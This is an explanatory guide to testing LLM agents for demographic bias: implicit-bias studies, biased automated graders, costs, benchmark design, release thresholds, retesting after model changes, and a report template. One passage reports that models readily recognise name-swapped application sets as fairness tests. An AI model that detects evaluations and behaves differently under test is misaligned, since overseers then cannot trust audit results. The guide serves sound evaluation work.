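Psychologists use implicit association tests to look for stereotypes that people do not state openly. Participants sort words and faces into pairs, and researchers compare their speed on pairings that fit a stereotype with their speed on pairings that contradict it. For a language model, the amount of reasoning it writes can serve as a substitute for reaction time.

*Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models* (Lee and Lai, 2025) used this method and found that o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 wrote more when they processed pairings that went against common associations. A test of final answers would miss this difference in effort. The difference doesn't establish that the models would decide unfairly, since the extra text could include a check for stereotypes.

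In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined whether implicit bias was linked to models' decisions. All ten models they tested showed implicit bias, most strongly for race and socioeconomic status, and stronger associations predicted more discriminatory choices in medical tasks. Such a correlation can help a tester decide where to look, but it can't replace a test of the medical decisions themselves, because some other feature of a model could influence both results.

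Studies disagree about whether reasoning reduces implicit bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction, while *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% in some settings. The effect varied by model and type of bias, so the retailer should test its agent with the reasoning setting it will use with customers or applicants.

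### Bias in automated graders

When another language model grades an agent's replies, any gap between groups may come from the grader. Eloundou and colleagues hid users' names from their grader for this reason, but hiding names does not hide dialect or writing style.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a preference unrelated to the candidates' quality. If applicants in one group use the grader's preferred writing tool more often, the grader could score that group higher even without information about who the applicants are.

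Suppose the returns agent succeeds in 85% of conversations with both standard-English and second-language customers. The grader recognises 97% of successes in the first group but only 90% in the second, because it sometimes misreads what the customer wanted. In both groups, it passes 10% of failures. The measured success rate is

measured rate = true rate × share of successes passed + (1 − true rate) × share of failures passed

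This gives 84% for standard-English customers and 78% for second-language customers. The grader creates the entire 6-point gap, yet its verdicts would still be correct about 93% of the time overall, so a single accuracy figure would hide the problem.

To find it, the retailer needs people to grade a random sample from each group, without seeing the automated verdicts. Some should know the dialect or language background of the customers, and at least two should grade each conversation so that the retailer can see how often people disagree. It can then calculate the grader's two rates for each group and correct the result:

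true rate = (measured rate − share of failures passed) / (share of successes passed − share of failures passed)

For second-language customers, this is (78% − 10%) / (90% − 10%), or 85%.

Detecting the difference between 97% and 90% with 80% power takes about 190 successful conversations per group, or roughly 225 per group including unsuccessful ones. Arcuschin and colleagues checked their automated grader against human judgements on 100 samples and found it 84% accurate, but did not report accuracy by group. The retailer can avoid much of this work by checking the order database for the correct refund and using a grader only for what the database can't show, such as whether the agent explained the policy clearly.

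### Checks before reporting a result

- Use at least two formats, including the one in which the agent will make real decisions. Report them separately if they disagree.
- Rotate the order of applicants and answer options so that each group appears in each position equally often.
- Plant a gap of the smallest size that matters, and confirm that the test finds it.
- Include a placebo, such as a hobby or a second name from the same group, and compare the group gap with the gap it produces.
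- Check every subsample for balance by comparing how the applications assigned to each group scored when they all carried the same name.

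## Adding fairness tests to routine agent evaluation

Suppose the retailer already tests its returns agent before releasing each new version. The suite has 100 tasks, and the agent attempts each one three times because its results vary, for a total of 300 runs. To compare four groups of customers, the retailer writes four versions of each request, one for each group, which raises the total to 1,200 runs. If a run costs $0.50, the bill rises from $150 to $600.

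Single decisions are far cheaper to test. Morla and colleagues put the cost of 1,080 AgentFairBench decisions at $2.20, or about a fifth of a cent each. Each decision is one call to a small model, with a prompt of about 212 tokens (the word pieces that providers charge for). Cost can hardly be the reason developers leave fairness out of such tests.

A returns agent calls its model at every step, and each call usually includes the whole conversation so far. If a conversation takes 20 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens, the model processes 210,000 tokens in total, about a thousand times as many as for one AgentFairBench decision. Providers often charge less for repeated text, but the simulated customer and any automated grader add their own calls. Morla and colleagues cite an agent evaluation that cost close to $40,000 for 21,730 runs, or about $1.84 each.

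Paying human participants $15 an hour for 1,200 conversations would add about $3,000 to the $600 cost of the agent, assuming they worked at the pace of Seshadri and colleagues' participants. A person also can't do the same task three times as if it were new, so the retailer would have to recruit more people instead of repeating runs.

The retailer can compare groups for the original $150 by using a different customer wording for each of the three runs it already pays for. It would then have no repeated runs to show how much the agent's results vary when the wording stays the same. Also, if two wordings give different results in one task out of five, the retailer could reliably detect only gaps of about 12 percentage points or more.

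### Choosing test cases adaptively

A tester can also save money by choosing each batch of cases based on earlier answers. Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues (2026) did this in *Audit Me If You Can* for systems that score texts, for example on how toxic a comment is. They wanted to know how much a system's AUC, its ability to rank positive cases above negative ones, differed between two groups.

The tester starts with a small, balanced set of cases and trains two small models to imitate the system's answers so far. One is trained to show the largest gap between groups that those answers allow, and the other the smallest. The tester then submits the cases on which the two models disagree most, because those answers narrow the range of possible gaps fastest, and repeats this until the two estimates of the gap are close.

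Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified sampling, which picks cases at random but keeps the groups in balance:

| Test data | Average error in the gap | Cases needed, adaptive | Cases needed, stratified |
|---|---|---|---|
| News comments | 0.02 | 144 | 5,956 |
| News comments | 0.05 | 80 | 452 |
| Biographies | 0.02 | 340 | 1,748 |
| Biographies | 0.05 | 148 | 212 |

The most impressive saving, a factor of 41, came from a comment filter that the researchers had deliberately biased and that had a gap of about 0.14. The biography test used a commercial model, GPT-4.1-mini, with a gap of about 0.02 to 0.045. An error of 0.02 could therefore be as large as the gap, and a more precise estimate would require more cases.

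The method also requires a large pool of cases with known groups and correct answers, about 50,000 in each of these tests. If the retailer has enough labelled applications, it might be able to use the method on the screening agent's scores. The method would be much harder to use on the returns agent, because each result is a whole conversation and the retailer has to write every task.

### Extending existing tasks or building a separate suite

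Extending existing tasks is useful mainly because they already have correct outcomes and grading. It also puts the group results next to the overall success rate, where people choosing an agent will see them. A separate suite is easier to ignore, as the history of HELM's leaderboards suggests.

*PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) built group comparisons into a general test of health agents. The agent talks to a simulated patient and has 15 tools for tasks such as booking appointments and refilling prescriptions. Each of the 1,200 scenarios specifies the patient's age group, gender identity and personality as well as the medical problem, so the researchers could compare groups without running more conversations.

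The study tested ten models, and two language models graded every conversation from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including safety and helpfulness. Overall scores differed by at most 0.11 points between age groups and 0.14 between gender identities. Nine of the ten agents were least helpful to either transgender women or transgender men. Claude Sonnet 5 had the widest gap in helpfulness, averaging 4.00 for transgender women and 4.19 for cisgender men.

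Chance alone probably doesn't explain the widest gap, which is 0.19. The benchmark has about 230 transgender women and 300 cisgender men, so that gap is roughly three or four standard errors. But the patients in the two groups were not matched. A language model wrote each patient's story after being told the patient's gender identity, and it may have given transgender patients different problems. The graders also saw the full patient record, so they could have caused part of the gap. Vatanparvar and colleagues compared the graders' scores with clinicians' on 75 conversations, but they don't report the agreement by patient group. They say clinicians need to review whether the differences are justified.

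The benchmark does not systematically vary race or language. It also assigns personalities independently of demographic group, which could hide differences in care between groups. GPT-5.5's score for judging how urgently patients needed care varied by 0.79 points between personality types, far more than any demographic gap. Sceptical, stoic and terse patients tended to do worst. If people in one group more often seem terse to an agent, they may get worse care in real life even though the benchmark shows no gap.

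A separate suite lets the tester write cases that can reveal a difference between groups. AgentFairBench includes many borderline profiles for this reason. In hiring, Anthropic's Haiku advanced 99.3% of the clearly strong candidates, 50.7% of the borderline ones and 0.2% of the clearly weak ones. A test with only strong and weak candidates would have found almost no difference between groups, even if the model was very biased about borderline candidates. The same problem arises if the retailer's agent already completes nearly all of its 100 tasks for everyone.

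Extending the existing tasks and adding some harder ones seems the better starting point for the returns agent. The screening agent needs its own matched sets because few general benchmarks contain job applications.

### The model or the whole system

A test of the model alone can be reused across agents. The developer of a popular model cannot test every shop's returns agent, and a retailer choosing between five models would prefer to compare them without building an agent for each.

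However, changing the software around a model can shift an agent's score by more than the gaps a tester is looking for. Vatanparvar and colleagues rewrote an agent's instructions to include rules for clinical screening and safety. Without any change to the model, this raised the agent's overall score by 0.21 points, more than the largest overall gap between demographic groups. They don't report whether the new instructions changed those gaps, so a company that edits its agent's instructions can't assume that an earlier fairness result still applies.

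The retailer can test models on their own to decide which ones to consider. Before a release, it should test the complete agent, including the order lookup, which might reject surnames with accents.

### Many groups or a few

With a fixed budget, each additional group makes every comparison less precise. The following table shows what the retailer could detect with about 1,200 runs, if it runs each task three times and two wordings give different results in one attempt out of five:

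| Groups | Tasks | Smallest gap the test would usually detect |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 200 | 5 to 9 points |
| 4 | 100 | 7 to 12 points |
| 12 | 33 | 12 to 21 points |

The lower figures apply if the differences between wordings are mostly random, and the higher ones if the same tasks go wrong every time. The table also does not adjust for false alarms, which become more likely with more comparisons.

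The argument for testing many groups is that a retailer can't find a problem in a group it never tests, and its largest groups are probably the ones that already complain effectively. But a test with 12 groups and 33 tasks would miss a 10-point gap more often than it would find one, and the retailer might be wrongly reassured by the result.

A reasonable compromise is to include two to four groups in the test for every release, chosen by who uses the service and who has the most to lose. The retailer can occasionally run a test with many more groups and treat any gap it finds there as a reason to collect more data.

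### One combined score or separate figures

A single score makes it easy to compare systems, and it can reflect the fact that some mistakes matter more than others. Mekky, El Herraoui and colleagues (2025), in *HALF*, combined 12 datasets from nine areas of use into a score from 0 to 100. They gave a weight of 3 to medicine, law, recruitment and mental health, 2 to education, recommendations and translation, and 1 to news summaries and general chat:

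HALF score = 100 × sum of (weight × fairness score) / sum of weights

If recruitment counts three times as much as chat, a model that scores 0.9 in recruitment and 0.3 in chat would get (3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3) / 4 = 0.75, compared with 0.6 for a plain average. The extra weight makes sense if losing a job opportunity matters more than getting a slightly stereotyped chat reply.

Mekky and colleagues tested eight models and report that weighting changed the ranking substantially. Their own figures don't support this. The scores they label "unweighted" match each model's result on one dataset, BBQ, rather than an average of all 12. A plain average of the 12 published scores looks quite different:

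| Model | HALF score | Published as "unweighted" | Plain average of the 12 scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 60.7 | 76.3 | 60.9 |
| o4-mini | 58.5 | 54.6 | 55.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 57.9 | 54.6 | 56.6 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 52.1 | 56.8 | 52.7 |
| GPT-4.1 | 47.6 | 60.3 | 48.6 |

Compared with the plain average, the weighted average only swaps the ranks of o4-mini and GPT-4.1-mini and, further down, those of two small Llama models. The published figures are better evidence that BBQ alone is a poor guide to results on the other datasets, since GPT-4.1 came second on BBQ but fifth overall.

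An average can also hide a very bad result. GPT-4.1 scored 0.10 on one of the mental health datasets, and a clinic would need to know that whatever the model's average was. Not every dataset compares demographic groups, either. One of the medical datasets measures how much misleading hints lower a model's accuracy. All 12 datasets test single responses rather than agents that carry out tasks.

Someone also has to choose the weights. Mekky and colleagues accept that the choice is subjective and note that translation would belong in the severe category if the text were medical. Morla and colleagues calculate a combined score for each area but refuse to average across areas, because the harms from a hiring score, an interest rate and a level of medical urgency are not comparable. They always publish the components alongside the score. Vatanparvar and colleagues warn that their overall score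 "is not a safety gate", since a model can fail on safety and still have a good average.

The retailer does not need to combine its two agents' results. If its managers insist on one number for the returns agent, the success rate of the worst-served group is more useful than an average of several gaps, provided there are only a few groups and the retailer has measured each one well.

### Public or held-out cases

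Publishing the test cases lets other people find mistakes in them. A clinician who reviewed AgentFairBench's triage cases rejected three of the researchers' labels because triage decides who is seen first and doesn't turn patients away. Outside reviewers are likely to notice similar problems.

Developers can train on public cases, deliberately or by accident, so Morla and colleagues keep 36 further profiles secret. They have published a digital fingerprint of each one, so outsiders can later confirm that nobody has swapped the profiles, but they can't use the fingerprints to judge the profiles' quality. Each secret profile also contains a rare string of characters. If a model can reproduce that string, its training data probably included the profiles.

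The researchers plan to run other people's models on the secret profiles and mark those results as verified. Every result they have published so far is self-reported, including their own.

A model can recognise that it is being tested even when the test cases are secret. Vohra and Ravikiran found that models nearly always identified sets of applications that differed only in the applicant's name as fairness tests, and a model could recognise this pattern in profiles it had never seen. The retailer should hide some cases from the staff who adjust its agent, make those cases look like ordinary requests, and replace some of them every year.

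### Blocking a release or only reporting the gap

Busy managers can ignore a fairness result that never affects a release. A fixed limit gives the result consequences and is harder to dismiss near a deadline.

Choosing the limit is difficult. In health care, CHAI's *Testing and Evaluation (T&E) Framework*, written by an industry coalition's working group on agents, warns that values from published studies are not universal pass marks and advises organisations to set thresholds against a local baseline. A local baseline is sensible for measures such as response time, but it can perpetuate an existing fairness gap. If the current returns agent has a 10-point gap and the rule is "no worse than now", the retailer would never have to reduce it.

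False alarms are another problem. Suppose the retailer compares three groups with standard-English customers on every build (each new version of the software) and blocks the build if any difference is statistically significant. Even if the agent serves everyone equally well, the rule could block as many as 14% of builds. With 20 builds a month, that means two or three false alarms, and staff would soon start rerunning the test until it passes. Rerunning also lets bad versions through. If a bad version has a 20% chance of passing each time, it has a 49% chance of passing at least once in three attempts.

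A team can also improve the test result without improving the service. If engineers see the 20 second-language phrases that caused failures, they can add those phrases to the agent's instructions. The measured gap then closes, but customers who use other phrases that cause failures still get poor service.

The choice of metric can have a similar effect. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how language models choose start-ups to invest in. Among the founders it funded, DeepSeek's 2025 model gave those from elite universities €30,435 more on average than the others. For its 2026 successor, the gap was only €9,403. But the gap in the share of founders who got any money had grown from 7 percentage points to 33. The new model funded about 91% of founders from elite universities, up from 62%, while the share for other founders barely changed. Under a rule based only on the amounts,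 the new model would have passed, even though it favoured elite universities much more strongly than the old one when deciding whom to fund.

Facchini also cites a study by Botelho and Wang in which GPT models avoided ranking women and minority founders last but did not make them more likely to win. The models would have passed under a rule that counted only last-place rankings.

### When a gap closes because service gets worse

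The most serious objection to a limit on the gap is that a developer can meet it by making the service worse for the group that gets the best results. Philosophers call this levelling down. Suppose the retailer blocks any version with a gap of more than 5 points, and it has to choose between two new versions:

| Version | Standard English | Second language | Gap in points | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
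| Current | 90% | 80% | 10 | |
| New version A | 82% | 80% | 2 | Pass |
| New version B | 95% | 88% | 7 | Blocked |

With version A, 8 in every 100 standard-English customers lose a correct return and second-language customers gain nothing. Version B is better for both groups, but the rule blocks it.

An engineer might cause this unintentionally by making the agent ask every customer for more evidence, which would slow down the customers it used to serve quickly. The gap would shrink, so the change would look like progress in a report that gave only the gap.

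The remedy is to publish each group's success rate alongside the gap and base the decision on both. For example, the retailer could require that no group's success rate falls noticeably between releases and that every group reaches at least 85%. Version A would fail both requirements, and version B would pass both.

Version B still fails 12% of second-language customers and 5% of the others. The retailer should release it but keep working on the gap. The objection is weaker for the screening agent, because interview places are limited.

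Morla and colleagues describe AgentFairBench as a screen. They treat a bad result as a reason to stop but advise against using a pass as clearance to release a system. A similar approach would suit the retailer. A bad result on a small, frequent test should lead to an investigation, and only a bad result on a larger test, with limits chosen in advance, should block a release.

### How often to retest

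New York City requires employers to have had their hiring software audited within the past year. Facchini's study is the most direct evidence on whether a result stays accurate for a year. It covers 248,400 requests, sent in three rounds in September 2025, September 2026 and, five weeks later, October 2026. Models from five providers read a start-up pitch and decided whether to invest and how much. Each comparison used the same pitch but varied the founder's name and university.

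Of the four models tested in 2025, only GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name a year later. Facchini sent it exactly the same prompts, with these results, in standard deviations of the amount invested:

| Comparison | September 2025 | September 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite and other universities | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Women and men | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| French and white American names | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.07 |
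| Chinese and US universities | −0.24 | −0.10 | −0.03 |

A joint test of nine such effects found that the overall pattern had changed during the year (p = 0.005). It is less certain which effects changed, because none of the nine differences was significant by itself after Facchini corrected for multiple tests and allowed for the small number of founder names. The cause is also unknown, because the 2025 records don't show which model answered each request.

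Some results changed much faster. Between September and October 2026, the advantage that Claude Fable 5.1 gave to elite universities rose from 0.71 to 0.88 under the same model name and settings. Facchini repeated each model's test only once and so cannot say whether the change was lasting or ordinary variation between runs.

Other aspects of the models' behaviour were stable. Founders from elite universities got more money in all 16 tests of the original pitch, across every provider. Facchini doesn't claim that this preference is unfair, and chose it partly because it was large enough to track. Testers can therefore use an old audit to decide what to test, but its figures may no longer be right.

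Providers decide when a model changes, and they give short notice. Facchini found that their stated notice periods for withdrawing a model ranged from none to six months. OpenAI and Mistral each promised six months but gave three for the models in the study. In October 2026, Google began sending requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash and announced the change on a web page. In July 2026, Anthropic put a model back into service with a new safety filter but did not change the model itself.

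An annual audit is therefore too infrequent for a hosted model. The retailer should retest whenever the provider announces a replacement, redirects a model name or changes a safety filter. Gao and colleagues found that the racial gap changed direction between generations of models, which is another reason to retest when the model changes. Because some changes come without notice, the retailer should also run a small test at regular intervals. Monthly seems reasonable, though Facchini's results do not identify an ideal interval. If the retailer downloads a model and runs it on its own computers, it controls when the model changes and can rely more on testing at those times.

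### A tiered plan

For the returns agent, these choices lead to three levels of testing. The costs again assume $0.50 a run:

| When | What to run | Cost | What to do about a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every build, and at least monthly | The existing 100 tasks, with a different customer wording for each of the three runs | $150 | Investigate and rerun on new tasks |
| Every change of model, and major changes to instructions or tools | 700 tasks in four customer wordings, plus a plain rewording as a placebo, including some held-out tasks | $1,750 | Block the release if a gap clearly exceeds the limit or a group's success rate clearly falls |
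| Every year or two, and before serving a new country or language | 1,200 conversations with 300 real people from four groups | About $3,600, plus recruitment fees | Correct the simulated customers, then fix the agent |

The test for model changes needs 700 tasks because the retailer wants evidence that any gap between two groups is small. If there is no gap, 700 tasks give about an 80% chance of showing that it is less than 5 points. About 350 tasks would be enough for a limit of 7 points. A retailer with only 100 tasks will have to write more, because repeating old tasks adds less information than running new ones.

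The study with real people is expensive, but with 75 people per group, each doing four tasks, it would reliably detect only gaps of about 14 points or more. Its main purpose is to find out whether the agent's success with simulated customers predicts its success with real ones.

The screening agent is much cheaper to test. Each of Facchini's model tests used 5,400 requests, which would cost about $11 at AgentFairBench's price. Real applications are longer than AgentFairBench's profiles of 40 to 75 words, and a larger model costs more per word, but the retailer could probably still afford a full matched test every month.

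At every level, the retailer should request a fixed version of the model where the provider offers one, and record which version answered each request. Facchini also recommends keeping the exact prompts and scoring rules. Otherwise, the retailer can't tell whether a new gap comes from the agent or from a change in the test.

### A template for the report

The example below covers a change of model. The retailer would fill in the two rows on success rates and gaps for every group it compares.

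| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| System | Returns agent 4.2, with the exact model version, instructions, tools and test dates |
| Groups | Customers who write standard English, a second language and two regional dialects; no results for customers who phone |
| Source of the wording | Messages from recruited speakers of each group, rewritten to fit the tasks |
| Tasks | 700, of which 200 are held out; 60 are new since the last test |
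| Main comparison, chosen in advance | Standard English and second language, with a limit of 5 points |
| Success rate for each group | Standard English 90%, second language 87% |
| Gap | 3 points, with a 90% interval from 0.2 to 5.8; failure rates of 10% and 13% |
| Change since the last release | Standard English unchanged, second language up 7 points |
| Checks on the test | Gap from the plain rewording, result of a planted gap, and the grader's accuracy for each group |
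| Other comparisons | All of them, including those that found nothing |
| Verdict | Insufficient information, because the interval extends past the limit; run more tasks before release |
| Next test | In one month, or sooner if the provider changes the model |
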